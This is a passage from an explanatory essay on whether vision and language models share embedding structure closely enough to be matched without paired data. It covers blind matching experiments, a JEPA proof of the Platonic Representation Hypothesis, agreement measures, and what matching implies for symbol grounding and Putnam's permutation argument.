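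They also gave an idealised argument for why this should happen. Imagine that dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5%, and both together in 4%. If dogs and leads were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5% of scenes, so they occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. If every photograph and every caption completely revealed its scene, we could calculate this factor of eight from the photographs alone or the captions alone. Some training methods make the similarity of two embeddings reflect the logarithm of this factor. With enough data, a vision model and a language model trained this way would arrange their embeddings identically, apart from a rotation.

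Real captions leave things out. Suppose writers mention every lead without a dog, but only a quarter of the leads attached to dogs, because those seem too obvious. "Lead" then appears in 2% of captions, and "lead" and "dog" appear together in 1%, so the factor falls from eight to five. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their argument fails when observations lose information.

### From ten classes to a hundred

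Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tested whether existing models agree closely enough for blind matching, using more than thirty vision models and 27 language models. For each class, such as cats, they averaged the vision model's embeddings of many pictures, and averaged the language model's embeddings of several short texts naming the class. Then they looked for the pairing with the least mismatch, much as in the table above.

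Ten classes of images can be paired with ten class names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to find the best pairing with certainty. Random pairing gets 10% of the classes right on average, and most models did better. The best vision model was DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without labels. It reached 80% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and 100% with a different language model on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes.

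A pairing with close to the lowest possible mismatch can still be mostly wrong. In one comparison, the pairings with the lowest possible mismatch averaged 0.32 and were always correct. A faster search method found pairings that averaged 0.55 and matched only 38% of the classes correctly.

Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. Schnaus and colleagues took their larger sets from two collections of 100 classes each, and chose the classes whose distances agreed best between the vision and language models under the correct pairing, which they had to know in advance. Accuracy was often high for sets of fewer than 40 classes, which shows that some groups of concepts can be matched blindly, but groups chosen without knowing the correct pairing might not be.

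They also tried a version in which nobody sorted the pictures. A program grouped the CIFAR-10 pictures by similarity, and blind matching gave each group one of the ten class names. With the best pair of models, 51% of the pictures received the right name.

*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) improves the matching by comparing the order of the distances instead of their sizes. In the small example, the order from shortest to longest is cat–dog, cat–car, dog–car for the words, and x–z, y–z, x–y for the pictures. Cats appear in the two shortest word distances and z in the two shortest picture distances, so cats must be z. The shortest distances, cat–dog and x–z, then show that dogs are x, which leaves y for cars. The paper proves that this method always finds the right pairing if there are at least three classes, no two distances within a representation are equal, and both representations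 put the distances in the same order.

On all 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 collection, their method matched 79% correctly, compared with 15% for the earlier method. However, the vision model in this test was CLIP, which had been trained on captions as well as photographs, so the two representations were not learned entirely independently.

Blind matching also becomes slow as the number of items grows. Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues say in *SOTAlign* (2026) that the solvers Schnaus and colleagues used can handle only a few hundred items. *SOTAlign* starts from a few known pairs and improves the fit using unpaired pictures and texts.

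### A proof, and the pairs it needs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for a family of models called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. Training makes the embeddings of the two inputs similar, but also keeps embeddings spread out overall so that the model can't give every input the same numbers.

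Suppose there are only three scenes, a cat, a dog and a car, and each is equally common. The training pairs relate them as follows:

| Scene | Paired with a cat | Paired with a dog | Paired with a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Dog | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Car | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Suppose the model stores one number for each scene, and the three numbers must have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best solution gives the cat and the dog 0.71 each and the car −1.41, for an average squared difference of 0.6 between paired scenes. Separating the cat from the dog, with 1.22 for one, −1.22 for the other and 0 for the car, would raise that average to 1.8.

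Suppose one model is trained on captions and another on photographs, with pairs that relate the scenes in these same proportions. If each caption and each photograph identifies its scene, the two models face the same mathematical problem. Both will find the same solution, except that one may have all its signs reversed. When the models store many numbers for each scene, their solutions may differ by a rotation, which here includes mirror images.

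The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from rotation. Balestriero and LeCun prove a limit on how far the two models' results can diverge when their training pairs relate the scenes differently.

The theorem doesn't specify which rotation connects the two models. In the example, one known pair would determine the signs, and a model with 384 numbers per scene would generally need 384 known pairs. Even with no known pairs, we could identify the car in the example, because it is the only scene far from the other two. But the cat and the dog have the same number, so we could never tell them apart using this representation.

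To test the theory, Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on captions from Flickr30k, which has five captions for each photograph. One model learned from pairs of captions of the same photograph, and another from pairs of fragments of a single caption. Two fragments share a writer's choice of words as well as a scene, so the second model should waste some of its capacity on wording. As expected, it matched a separately trained vision model less closely than the first model did. A text model trained to predict the next word matched the vision model slightly less closely still.

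They then trained a larger text model on descriptions of 940 million web images and matched it to DINOv2 without any image-caption pairs, using a newer method from Schnaus and colleagues. The pictures came from one half of a collection and the captions from the other half, so no caption described any of the pictures. On new data, an average of 1.8% of candidates were closer than the true match. The same alignment let them classify CIFAR-10 pictures by name with 86% accuracy.

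The ordinary language model Qwen3-8B also reached 1.8%, so this success doesn't require the special training pairs, although Qwen3-8B is about 70 times larger than the model trained on them. The pairs mattered more with fewer pictures and captions, as in a smaller test on Flickr30k. There, the model trained on the pairs ranked the right caption first for about 16% of 1,000 pictures, though results varied widely between runs. No other text model exceeded 0.3%.

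### How much do vision and language models agree?

A common measure of agreement between a vision model and a language model uses about a thousand photographs and their captions. For each photograph, we find the ten photographs closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then count how many of those captions belong to those photographs. By chance, the overlap would be about 1%.

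*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reported overlaps above 30% for the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models on two collections with good captions. This was higher than the agreement between the picture and text halves of CLIP, even though CLIP was trained to align them. But two vision models, or two language models, reached about 50%. On a third collection, whose short captions came from Wikipedia, the overlap between one vision model and one language model peaked at 14%.

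It is less clear whether agreement keeps growing as models improve. Herbst and colleagues report that *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Sophia Koepke and colleagues, found that newer language models no longer followed the trend Huh's team had reported. Herbst's team found only a weak to moderate trend with short, noisy captions, but a stronger one when people had described the photographs in detail. The trend survived when a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

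Such scores can also be misleading because they depend partly on a model's size and shape. Fabian Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed correcting them for the score expected if two models had nothing in common. The stronger trend that Herbst and colleagues found remained after this correction.

In Balestriero and LeCun's Flickr30k test, an untrained text model scored exactly 1%, the same as chance. However, Schnaus and colleagues report that shuffling correctly paired captions and pictures reduced agreement even with untrained networks. This may be because an untrained network preserves some similarities between its inputs, such as the words that two captions share. Some agreement could therefore come from the data rather than from anything the models learned.

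Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that the shared arrangement can also affect what models do. They calculated which change to the activity of a language model trained only on text would make it output "elephant" instead of "dog". They rotated this change to fit a second model, which answers questions about pictures, and added it while that model was processing a photograph of a dog. The second model's answer was then an elephant. Similar rotations worked on image classifiers that had never processed text. These results are relevant to Shea's requirement that a system *use* a structure for that structure to represent anything. But the matching wasn't blind, because Murphy and Brostow calculated each rotation from hundreds of known pairs of words or class names.

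### Does a match ground either side?

Ramidi and Scharp think agreement between representations could solve the symbol grounding problem. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they note that human writing partly reflects how the world is arranged, and they say the same of photographs. They suggest a language model's words can have meaning because their patterns of use match patterns in the world and "are caused in the right way".

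The second condition seems to matter most. If a causal chain from dogs through people to texts can make a model's word "dog" refer to dogs, it can do so whether or not the model's embeddings match a vision model's. Schnaus and colleagues expect that nobody could match "freedom of speech" to pictures blindly, because it appears in texts but hardly in photographs. Being unable to match the phrase to pictures is no reason to think it refers to nothing.

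A match doesn't guarantee reference either. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar positions among their neighbours, and that pictures of dragons are close to pictures of snakes and monsters. Blind matching might correctly pair the two words with each other and with the pictures, but there are no dragons for them to refer to. Ramidi and Scharp use this example against the idea that shared structure reveals the fundamental nature of reality. It also shows that shared stories, as well as a shared world, can make two representations agree.

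Matching can pass reference from one representation to another. In Ramidi and Scharp's version of the octopus story, the octopus has a camera. If it already knows what its picture embeddings refer to, it could align them with the islanders' words and work out what "coconut" refers to without ever having seen one. The pictures are causally connected to the things in front of the camera, and on some theories that could be enough for the picture embeddings to refer. If they referred to nothing, matching them with words would only connect two sets of ungrounded symbols.

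Matching is much easier when a few links are already known. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Kaarina Aho and colleagues in which a learner had to match two new words with two new images, using their similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Lewis's "Jack the Ripper" example also uses known links to work out unknown ones.

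With blind matching, the greenhouse controller could connect z1 with the word "heater" without anyone telling it which variable the word goes with, though people would still have to write about heaters. Three variables would probably be too few for this to work reliably. A controller that had also learned about vents, pumps, frost and several kinds of plant would have a better chance.

### Human contributions to the experiments

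None of these experiments removes people from the process:

| What people supplied | Where it mattered | Could a machine do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and captions | Every match between words and pictures | Not if the aim is to learn human words |
| Photographs | Every vision model | A robot could take its own |
| Classes and their names | The tests with 10 or 100 classes | A program can group the pictures, but people still supply the names |
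| A choice of classes that match well | The larger tests by Schnaus and colleagues | Only by accepting lower accuracy |
| Pairs of captions of one photograph | Balestriero and LeCun's text models | Fragments of one caption can replace them, with less agreement |

Photographs may carry some human meaning. Ramidi and Scharp note that cameras record the wavelengths people can see, usually from eye level. People also tend to photograph the things they talk about. Vision and language models may therefore agree partly because both learn from what interests people. Images from a camera fixed to a greenhouse roof would provide a fairer test of matching by structure alone, though the matching would probably be less successful.

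Most of the web descriptions that Balestriero and LeCun used came from a captioning program that processes images through CLIP. Their text model never received a picture, but it learned from descriptions written by a system already trained to connect pictures with words.

The choice of training pairs is a subtler form of help. When two captions are paired because they describe the same photograph, a model can learn from the pairing that they concern one scene, but not what the scene contains. Pictures can be paired by when they were taken. Vision models that Balestriero and LeCun trained on different frames of the same video clip agreed slightly better with text models than vision models trained on parts of single frames did. People had still cut the videos into clips, but a robot could pair pictures that its camera took a few seconds apart.

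All the matches with words fail the looser reading of "without human help", because people wrote the texts. A match between two of the controller's own sensors could pass, but it would rarely need to be blind. When a camera and a current meter run at the same time, for example, their readings can be paired by timestamp.

### Permutations in practice

With ten everyday categories, the best-fitting of more than three million pairings was sometimes entirely correct. This weakens the worry that a representation might be so symmetrical that many pairings fit equally well. Real embeddings seem to be much less symmetrical than a greenhouse with two interchangeable devices. But with 100 classes, accuracy was 79%, so about one class in five was still matched incorrectly.

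Matching by structure does not refute Putnam's permutation argument, because he rearranges the relations along with the things. In the small example, swapping the cats and dogs raised the mismatch from 0.09 to 1.49, but only because the picture distances stayed the same. If we replace those distances with "distance\*", defined as 4.1 between x and y, 4.8 between y and z, and 1.2 between x and z, the wrong pairing scores 0.09 and the right one 1.49.

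The researchers running these experiments calculate both sets of distances from the models' own numbers by a fixed rule, so they wouldn't use distance\*. This is a version of Newman's way out, because the rule settles the relation in advance. A machine could follow such a rule without having a word for distance. Lewis's reply to Putnam also applies, since reinterpreting the word "distance" wouldn't change which numbers the machine subtracts.
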